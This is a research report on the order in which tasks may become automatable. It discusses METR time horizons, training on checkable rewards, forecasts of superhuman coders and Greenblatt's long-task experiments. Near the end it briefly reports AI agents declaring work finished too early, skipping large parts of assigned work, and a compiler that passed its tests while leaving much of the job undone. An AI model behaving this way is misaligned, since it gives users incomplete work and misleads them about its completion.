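# Do long, vaguely specified tasks come last for AI? The order in which tasks become automatable

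## What makes a task long or underspecified, and how its difficulty for AI is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models already do some of the work that people do at a computer, but they do other parts of it badly or not at all. Many forecasts assume that AI will learn to do short tasks with clear instructions first, and long tasks with unclear goals and many interdependent parts last. If that is right, AI could take over most small office and programming jobs while people go on running companies and research programmes for years. If it is wrong, some of the work that looks safest could be automated early.

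A programmer receives a bug report with a test that fails until the bug is fixed. The job may take an hour, the goal fits in one sentence, and a computer can confirm success in seconds. The head of a research team, by contrast, has to decide what the team should study next year without being given a list of options. The right choice depends on who is on the team, what rival groups are doing and which results arrive in the meantime. Two years later, her colleagues may still disagree about whether she chose well.

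### Four properties in one claim

The research decision differs from the bug fix in at least four ways, and an AI could fail at it because of any of them. Each of these differences can also occur without the others.

A long task is one that takes a skilled human many hours, days or months, regardless of how long the AI needs. A task can be long without being underspecified. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a test task that takes a skilled programmer about eight hours. The programmer must rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, keeping all its functions and aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up. The goal is exact, nobody else is involved, and the result can be checked by timing the tool and running a set of tests.

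A task is underspecified when its instructions leave open what to do or what counts as success. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to "bring up the numbers for Thursday" without saying which numbers. This task is still short and easy to check, since it takes two minutes and the manager can see at a glance whether the assistant has brought up the right table.

A task has interacting parts when a choice about one component or person changes the right choice for others. For example, suppose eight exams must fit into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Moving one exam can force two others to move, even though the rule is precise, the puzzle takes minutes, and anyone can check a finished timetable against the class lists.

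A task is checkable if the AI or its trainers can test the result cheaply, quickly and reliably. Some short, precise questions aren't checkable. For example, a well-read person can estimate in a few minutes the probability that a treaty will still be in force in 2040, but no one can score the estimate until then. Such tasks require judgment, the ability to make good choices when no quick test shows which choice is right. Some authors call this taste.

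Ordinary work mixes length, vagueness, involvement of other people and difficulty of checking. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that people may disagree about the quality of the finished product. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) mostly leave all this out. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's hostile review of the best-known measurement, quotes its makers' own list of differences from real work: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit the resources available, and few penalize a mistake. Witkin dismisses the measurement because of these differences, but the list can also be read as a description of what the measurement isolates, which is length, with the other three kept close to zero. Results from such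 tasks are therefore decent evidence about length but only weak evidence about the other three.

The separation is not perfect, because some dependence between steps is part of what "long" means. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, since a thousand people could each take one. A long task in this sense is hard to split up. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

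### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its central measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on the task. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. The 2025 tasks ranged from 1 second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, repairing the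 input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a data conversion script whose rules must be inferred from examples takes 56 minutes.

The AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes copies of itself to delegate to. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task, and METR now does six runs. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

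The last step fits a curve to these results. METR assumes that the probability of success falls with the logarithm of human time along an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *β* for each model. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure:

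$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

In this form *α* equals *β* log₂ *h*, and every doubling of human time takes the same amount, *β*, off the log-odds.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6. A one-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so its log-odds are 0.6 and its probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), about 65%. Other lengths follow in the same way:

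| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. This fivefold drop is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve also falls slowly, so the invented model still completes nearly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours and fails at one in seven that take fifteen minutes.

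The formula uses the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for its difficulty, and treats each doubling of that time as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption by fitting a flexible curve to METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost in a straight line outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. Their model predicted held-out results better than the standard one. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

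### What the number does not mean

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, wrote a note for METR to correct common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures the amount of human labour in a task, but it is most often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. Nor does running for thirty hours show that an agent has a thirty-hour horizon.

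The human in the comparison is also new to the project. METR advises reading "two hours" as the time a competent new hire or freelance contractor would need. On repair jobs that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's success rate fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a ten-hour horizon would cover jobs that take an experienced insider between half an hour and two hours.

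A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be much more or less reliable on individual tasks of that length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, properties other than length could matter a lot.

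Horizon estimates have wide error bars. Kwa's METR note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. For its successor, Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon is about 12 hours, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide because too few tasks are hard enough for the newest models to fail, which leaves the fitted curve poorly constrained at long task lengths.

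The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts on a typical task, and for 29% of tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded and only 110 of 189 tasks had a successful attempt. Kwa explains that METR leaves failed attempts out of the average because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That choice probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people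 would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data can't be used to check.

So the trend is more certain than any single point on it, at least over the range of task lengths that people have timed. Beyond that range, the meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear. In a METR note, Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with a human, so results on them could not settle which meaning applies.

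### The series from March 2025 to November 2026

The first version, Time Horizon 1.0, appeared in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 207 days since 2019, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only 5 of those 31. By then, both the old and new suites gave a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period. For more recent models, the new suite gave shorter doubling times than the old one: 131 days instead of 165 for models since 2023, and 89 instead of 109 for models since 2024.

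METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new task suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The figures in the press are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the best models' time horizon at about one human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than January's 89 days, but the change of tasks from version 1.0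 to 1.1 had by itself moved the figure by 20 days, so the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown.

### Why checking matters for training

Ease of checking affects how developers train a model as well as how evaluators grade it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program checks each result, for instance by running tests on its code or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. No human has to show the model how to solve the problem or read its answers. The method needs a check that can be run at great scale and is hard to satisfy by cheating, and no such check exists for a choice of research direction. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers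 of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

This may make METR's time horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Kwa's METR note observes that any task a computer can grade could also be used for training, and that developers train heavily on tasks of this type. Automatically graded tasks may therefore resemble what models have practised more closely than ordinary work does.

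### Gaps in level, gaps in growth rate, and automation in practice

One kind of task can "come later" than another in two senses. AI's time horizon on it may be shorter at a given moment (a gap in level), or that horizon may lengthen more slowly (a gap in growth rate).

If the horizon is shorter on one kind of work than another but both grow at the same rate, the delay between them is fixed. Suppose the horizon is ten hours on checkable programming and six minutes on some vaguer kind of work. That gap is a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the vaguer work reaches ten hours some 27 months after programming did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts this arithmetic but attacks the forecasts that rely on it. If one horizon grows more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Suppose both start at one hour, and one doubles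 every four months while the other takes eight. They stand at 64 hours and 8 hours after two years, and at 4,096 and 64 after four. The slower one reaches 64 hours two years late and 4,096 hours four years late.

A comparison at one date can show that AI does worse on messy tasks, but not whether it is also improving more slowly on them. Kwa and colleagues compared models from several years and scored each task's messiness from 0 to 16 by counting the real-world complications present. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks of the same length, but success improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

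Both calculations assume steady doubling. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a fixed gap in level closes sooner. There is a reasonable argument that this will happen eventually, because an AI that could do everything a person can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. In the METR note, Kwa accepts this argument but adds that there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing the one parameter that controls this effect can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

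Even a long time horizon only shows what a model can do in a test. A task is automated in practice only when people hand it over and stop doing it themselves. If a model succeeds half the time, someone has to find out which attempts failed, and where checking is slow, that may take as much work as doing the task. According to Kwa's METR note, some critical, hard-to-check tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at a 99% success rate, because that would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work, because an AI that needs help half as often will tend to fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To convert a horizon into hours saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing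 when they do real tasks with AI.

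## The case that long, vague and interconnected tasks come last

The idea that machines take over well-specified work first is older than language models. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers had taken over American workers' routine tasks, meaning those a machine could do by following explicit programmed instructions, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They combined a government dictionary of occupations with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998, and found that from the 1970s work shifted away from routine tasks and towards problem-solving and complex communication. The shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, it was too small to be statistically significant.

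To explain why the rest stayed with people, they quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." A driver who can't say how she judges a gap in traffic can't turn that skill into a program. This argument doesn't depend on how long a task takes. One of their examples of nonroutine work, deciphering the handwriting on a cheque, takes a few seconds. They also wrote that such tasks did "not (yet)" suit computers. Language models have since removed the barrier they had in mind, because a model learns from examples and nobody has to write down the rules. But the model needs those examples, or at least some sign of whether it has done well, and long, vague tasks provide little of either.

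*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) introduced task length into the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wanted to replace that single threshold with a scale. On his scale, a "t-AGI" outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert may spend time *t* on a task. A one-second AGI can recognize objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most individual tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-month AGI can found a startup or supervise a large project, and a one-year AGI can do more or less everything. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute ones. When a reader asked how fast *t* would grow, he guessed tenfold every eighteen months, or a doubling every 5.4 months. METR later measured doubling times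 of about 6.8 months for the period since 2019 and 4.3 months for models since 2023, but only on software tasks, which is a much easier standard than "most cognitive tasks".

One commenter, who had helped to design a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), objected that tasks that take a month can differ in kind. He expected AI to be able to summarize a 10,000-page book soon, though this would take a person a month. He had spent a similar time inventing concepts for a device unlike anything described on the internet, and he thought language models would never do that. Ngo, who originated the scale, replied that he expected one-month tasks to become automatable closer together than one would otherwise expect, but not all at once.

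### Long tasks give developers little to learn from

Suppose a developer can give a model a million hours of practice. If each practice task takes an hour, the model gets a million outcomes to learn from. If each takes a working year of 2,000 hours, it gets only 500, and each outcome reflects thousands of decisions without showing which of them were good. Ngo adds that long tasks use up calendar time, so developers can't simply buy more data.

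Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned this into a cost estimate. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her report compares the computation needed to train such a model with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. For a neural network the estimate is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

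A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. *F* is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of work a person gets through in a second. *H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds of work the model must do before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. *P* is the number of adjustable values in the model. *K* and *α* describe how the need for data grows with *P*, and the model needs *KP*^*α* horizons' worth of practice.

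Cotra's central value for *F* is about 10^16. If the model needs 10^15 horizons' worth of practice, a round number that fits the low end of her results, the cost rises with *H* as follows:

| Effective horizon length | Training computation |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^31 FLOP |
| 1 minute | 6 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 1 working year | 7.2 × 10^37 FLOP |

The model is the same in every row, so the longer wait for feedback alone multiplies the compute needed by seven million. Cotra's own median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on *H*, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. She thought a long horizon might be unavoidable because natural selection may have shaped the most important abilities over generations that each lasted many years.

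However, Cotra explained why the effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but much of what a model must learn for it is how to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on that with every word. The right reply also usually depends on the last thing the customer said. A year-long project might likewise consist mostly of skills that a model can pick up in minutes. One reply to Ngo's post estimated the total training compute at about 10^29 FLOP, because its writer expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. He thought Cotra and others had in mind something like 10^36, because they expected a great deal of training on long tasks.

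Events since 2020 favour the lower figure, though not conclusively. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's largest error was about training efficiency, not horizons. She had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this raised effective computation 10.7-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23, six years of growth at that rate gives about 10^29, which is less than the table's figure for a horizon of one second. Yet AI systems now complete many programming tasks that take people hours. Cotra was estimating the computation needed for a far more capable model than these, so the comparison doesn't refute her formula. It does suggest that developers have not had to increase training computation anywhere near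 as fast as task length. Whether this continues depends on how far skills learned on short, checkable tasks carry over to work that nobody can check quickly.

### A project is more than its tasks

An AI that could do every task in a project might still be unable to do the project. Steve Newman, one of the three programmers behind what became Google Docs, makes this argument in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025). When he finishes one piece of a large program, he has also learned something about the problem. He may have found a trick for testing similar code, or picked up one of twenty small hints that eventually make him rethink the whole design. If a separate AI agent does each piece and its memory is then wiped, what it learned is lost.

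Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built Writely, the first version of Google Docs, in four months, or about one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, which made software for searching huge volumes of computer logs, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Its product ran on thousands of servers, so engineers could not keep up by fixing faults one at a time. They had to review a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category. Midway through, the largest customer left and few new ones were signing up. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was speed at low cost, a minor detail in the original plan, and spent several years rebuilding around it.

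Newman says he could not have done this in 2005, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way. He is replying to forecasters who think an AI able to plan, notice mistakes and correct them over a month could repeat those skills over a year. He argues that large projects also require picking the relevant details out of a mass of information, getting better at the particular project over time, and noticing where the team keeps getting stuck. He would therefore consider software engineering fully automated only once AI can handle projects of 100 person-years.

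At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. When Newman wrote, the best models had a time horizon of about two hours, between 16 and 17 doublings short. At seven months per doubling, they would succeed at 200,000-hour tasks half the time by around 2035, and he allows a few more years for full competence. With doublings every four months, the date moves to the early 2030s. The press figures for METR's November 2026 update, a horizon of one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, would bring the 50% mark forward to about mid-2030.

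Newman's bar may be too high for METR's scale. As Kwa explains in his METR note, the time horizon counts serial labour, and Scalyr's engineers worked in parallel. Counting only ten years of serial labour, or 20,000 hours, removes more than three doublings. But it also leaves out the coordination between dozens of people, which is a large part of what made Scalyr difficult.

Other people doubt that important work comes in such large units. A reader who does language-model research told Newman that the average project in his field takes three or four months, that even major ones rarely last more than nine, and that the longest are easy to split up. Ngo thinks projects that take people more than a year, including the proof of Fermat's last theorem, are also easy to split up. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that if many employees leave an AI company within a year, then a chain of people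 who each stay for less than a year can do valuable work. But newcomers can ask the colleagues who stayed, which weakens this argument. Companies might also reorganize projects so that the pieces suit AI. Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, even though the machines couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

Two projects by one founder are weak evidence, and they differ in more than size. Writely was a startup with no specification, so its goals were vague, but by Newman's account this caused its three programmers little trouble. His comparison is therefore better evidence that size and interdependence make a project hard than that vagueness does.

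### From a benchmark to an engineer's job

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate how far an AI that excels at a benchmark is from being a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. They wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. They started with an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks on which a program can score an attempt at any time. Between that AI and the superhuman coder they placed a series of steps, each of which adds a new difficulty and keeps all the earlier ones.

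Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 rate of progress. These are their medians:

| Step | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code, up from 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
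| Feedback loops | No tests provided, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Difficulties the forecasters have not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

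Lifland and Jurkovic consider length the largest obstacle and expect vague goals to add only a few months. The FutureSearch forecasters think vagueness will take longer to overcome than length. One reason is that AI agents on RE-Bench owed much of their success to adjusting settings and checking the new score, a method that fails when there is no score to check. The agents ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. The forecasters also expect agents to struggle with the unstated, changing preferences of dozens of people in a company.

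Lifland was torn. He thought an AI able to do long, difficult projects with good feedback would already have most of the skills that vaguer projects need. But progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work were smaller than he expected, and he suspected that AIs were trying many things and keeping what worked. His 80% interval for the step runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic used METR's data to check how much earlier models had reached the same success rate on less messy tasks. The delay was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. Each figure rests on one pair of models, so the shorter delay for longer tasks could easily be chance.

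The list isn't evidence that vague tasks come after long ones, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that order when they wrote it. They defined each step as strictly harder than the one before, so an AI that was good at vague one-day tasks but bad at tidy one-month tasks wouldn't fit anywhere on it. The list also ends before the work that people most often expect to come last, which is deciding which experiments are worth doing. A superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments, although both forecasters expect it to be at least as good as a median researcher at choosing them.

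The gaps are not large. Adding up the medians gives about three and a half years for Lifland and a little over six for FutureSearch, and both totals would be shorter if AI speeds up AI research along the way. In May 2025 Lifland moved this model's median date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because he changed how the model handled diminishing returns in research. Someone who accepts every row of the table can believe that vague and interconnected work will be automated last and still expect that to happen within a few years.

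### Benchmarks leave out the work in question

Witkin argues that METR's rising trend line shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers, because it measures progress only on the kind of task METR tested. Those tasks don't involve other people, and most take place in surroundings that change only when the AI acts. When METR split its tasks by messiness, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

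Witkin also disputes the trend itself. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Defenders of the graph reply that if all the human times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. He answers that the factor probably varies. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute, but she might do a "ten-hour" task in one hour. Correcting for that would shorten the long tasks' times the most and make the line less steep.

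In his METR note, Kwa concedes that METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. He adds that METR tends to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the results. He also notes that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test made of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

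He defends the slope of one doubling every six to seven months over the long run, which would bring a one-month horizon in 2030. He argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length matter little. Witkin's own scenario can be used to check this. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really take a tenth of the recorded time and the shortest are correct, the span shrinks to a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings, and a doubling time of 207 days becomes 276. Witkin is right about the direction of the error, but growth would still be exponential, at a rate about a quarter slower.

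The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the speed-up seen in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which that year's leading models were being compared. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than older ones', which lowered some horizons by as much as 20%.

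Neither Kwa's defence nor these doubts settle what happens outside the benchmark. AI improved at a similar rate on METR's messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that progress on messy work hasn't stalled, but none of those tasks involved another person. A benchmark that leaves out collaborative, open-ended work can't show whether AI is improving at it. That would take tests that include colleagues and changing goals, or records of what AI does in real jobs.

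## The case that ease of checking matters more than length

Some long work gives feedback throughout, although the arguments for putting long tasks last mostly assume that it gives little until the end. A programmer rebuilding an old accounting program in a new language may need a year, but on any afternoon she can run both versions on the same invoices and see where the results differ. If AI struggles with long tasks mainly because feedback is missing, it should be able to do this job much earlier than its length suggests, and it should still fail at some jobs that take a person only an hour but give little feedback.

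Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defended this view in April 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He concluded that AI could often do software jobs that would take people months or years, as long as the result was easy and cheap to check and the job needed few new ideas. At the time, METR's highest estimate of the length of task AI could do was about 12 hours.

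### Why cheap checking helps twice

Easy checking helps in training because an automatic check can supply the reward. Developers can also use its scores to choose between training methods.

Easy checking also helps while the AI is doing the job. Greenblatt describes an AI that writes a set of tests, then spends a very long time changing its program and rerunning them. The tests expose many of its bad decisions, and it can go back and fix them. Several AIs can write separate sets of tests so that one AI's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project.

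An invented example shows how much finding and fixing errors can matter. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, an AI gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the project. The AI's chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose tests let the AI find and fix 99 of every 100 errors. The chance of a lasting error falls to 0.01% per step, and the same 1,000-step project succeeds about 90% of the time. Real projects are less tidy, since tests miss some kinds of error far more often than others.

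Greenblatt ranks tasks by who can check them. AI does best when it can easily check its own work. It does much worse when the trainers can check the answer but the AI can't, as when it has to predict an experimental result that the trainers withhold. It does only slightly worse than that when the trainers can't easily check either, as when it chooses a research programme. If he is right about the sizes of these drops, being able to test and fix work during the task helps AI more than the extra training that trainers' checks make possible.

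This ranking may also explain why METR's tasks don't count as easy to check, even though a program scores nearly all of them. An AI that can't see the score while it works has to judge for itself whether it has finished. Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds would raise METR's results moderately, but most of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are harder to check and to improve step by step, and many of the unsolved ones are not typical software jobs.

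He adds a second dimension, how much a task depends on unpublished ideas. An AI can fix a thousand failing tests one at a time, but it can't reach a clever new algorithm by small repairs. He gives programs that depend heavily on algorithms and systems that run on many computers at once as examples of software that is hard to build this way even when the goal is clear. Other software just requires a very large number of separate tasks.

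### Months or years instead of hours

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. The estimate assumes a good scaffold and a budget for computing and experiments about equal to what a person would cost. He put this horizon at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about 4 times.

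METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in its tests at the time, shows what these factors mean:

| Factor | Time horizon on easily checked software tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 (METR's own tasks) | 12 hours |
| 4 | 48 hours, just over a working week |
| 20 | 240 hours, or 6 working weeks |
| 100 | 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks |

Lee reports a wide interval around the 12-hour estimate, so 20 times that figure could be anywhere from 100 to 1,320 hours. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, easily checked software is about 17 months ahead of METR's mix of tasks.

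For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon nearer to hours or days than to months. If the two figures are 2,000 hours and 20 hours, they are 6.6 doublings apart, and *β* in METR's logistic curve is about 0.33, just over half the value in the example near the start of this report. With a curve this flat, length is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. Greenblatt attributes most of the spread to differences between tasks rather than to luck on each attempt, so an AI might finish one job that takes a person a year and fail at another that takes a day.

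None of these horizons comes from a measurement like METR's. Greenblatt inferred them from a handful of demonstrations, some of them his own.

### Greenblatt's own trials

He wrote a scaffold that mostly splits a job into pieces and hands them to separate copies of a model. He then gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, its program matched or nearly matched a large commercial one in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. He expected the other project to produce an impressive program that would still be mostly worse than the best free one of its kind.

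The AI had some help from Greenblatt, who spent one or two hours writing guidance about goals, metrics and tools, and later had to remind it of its priorities and push it to continue. It tended to declare itself finished before trying any serious improvements. Its code was poor, even though he had instructed it to clean the code up regularly. He suspects that 15 minutes of human advice per day would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

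Greenblatt chose not to name the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates. He also counts useful work done, while METR counts tasks completed. If an AI did six months' worth of a five-year project, METR would count the task as failed even though the AI had done a lot of useful work.

His other trials went less well. He asked the AI to improve a piece of AI research whose results were still easy to check, but which people had already optimized heavily. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones to pursue further, so it spent most of its time on small adjustments. It also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

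He also tried to automate small projects in AI safety research, which are usually harder to check. Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work until he changed his prompts and scaffold. After that, the system could do relatively straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The main remaining problem was poor judgment, which he thinks is improving more slowly than other skills. He partly made up for it by having the AI work much more thoroughly than a person would, which included doing a lot of low-value work.

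### A compiler and a set of rebuilt programs

Greenblatt also cites a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. It's a large piece of software, but a programmer can test it by compiling existing programs and checking that they run correctly. One reader of his post objected that Claude had done only the easier parts of the job. He cited a published comparison in which Claude's compiler was more than 100,000 times slower than GCC, a standard C compiler. If so, an AI can leave much of a job undone and still pass its tests, since a test that only compares outputs doesn't penalize slowness.

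MirrorCode is a more systematic test. The research organization Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also funded it. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Greenblatt knew of these results before he published his post, so they are part of the basis for his view and can't be an independent test of it.

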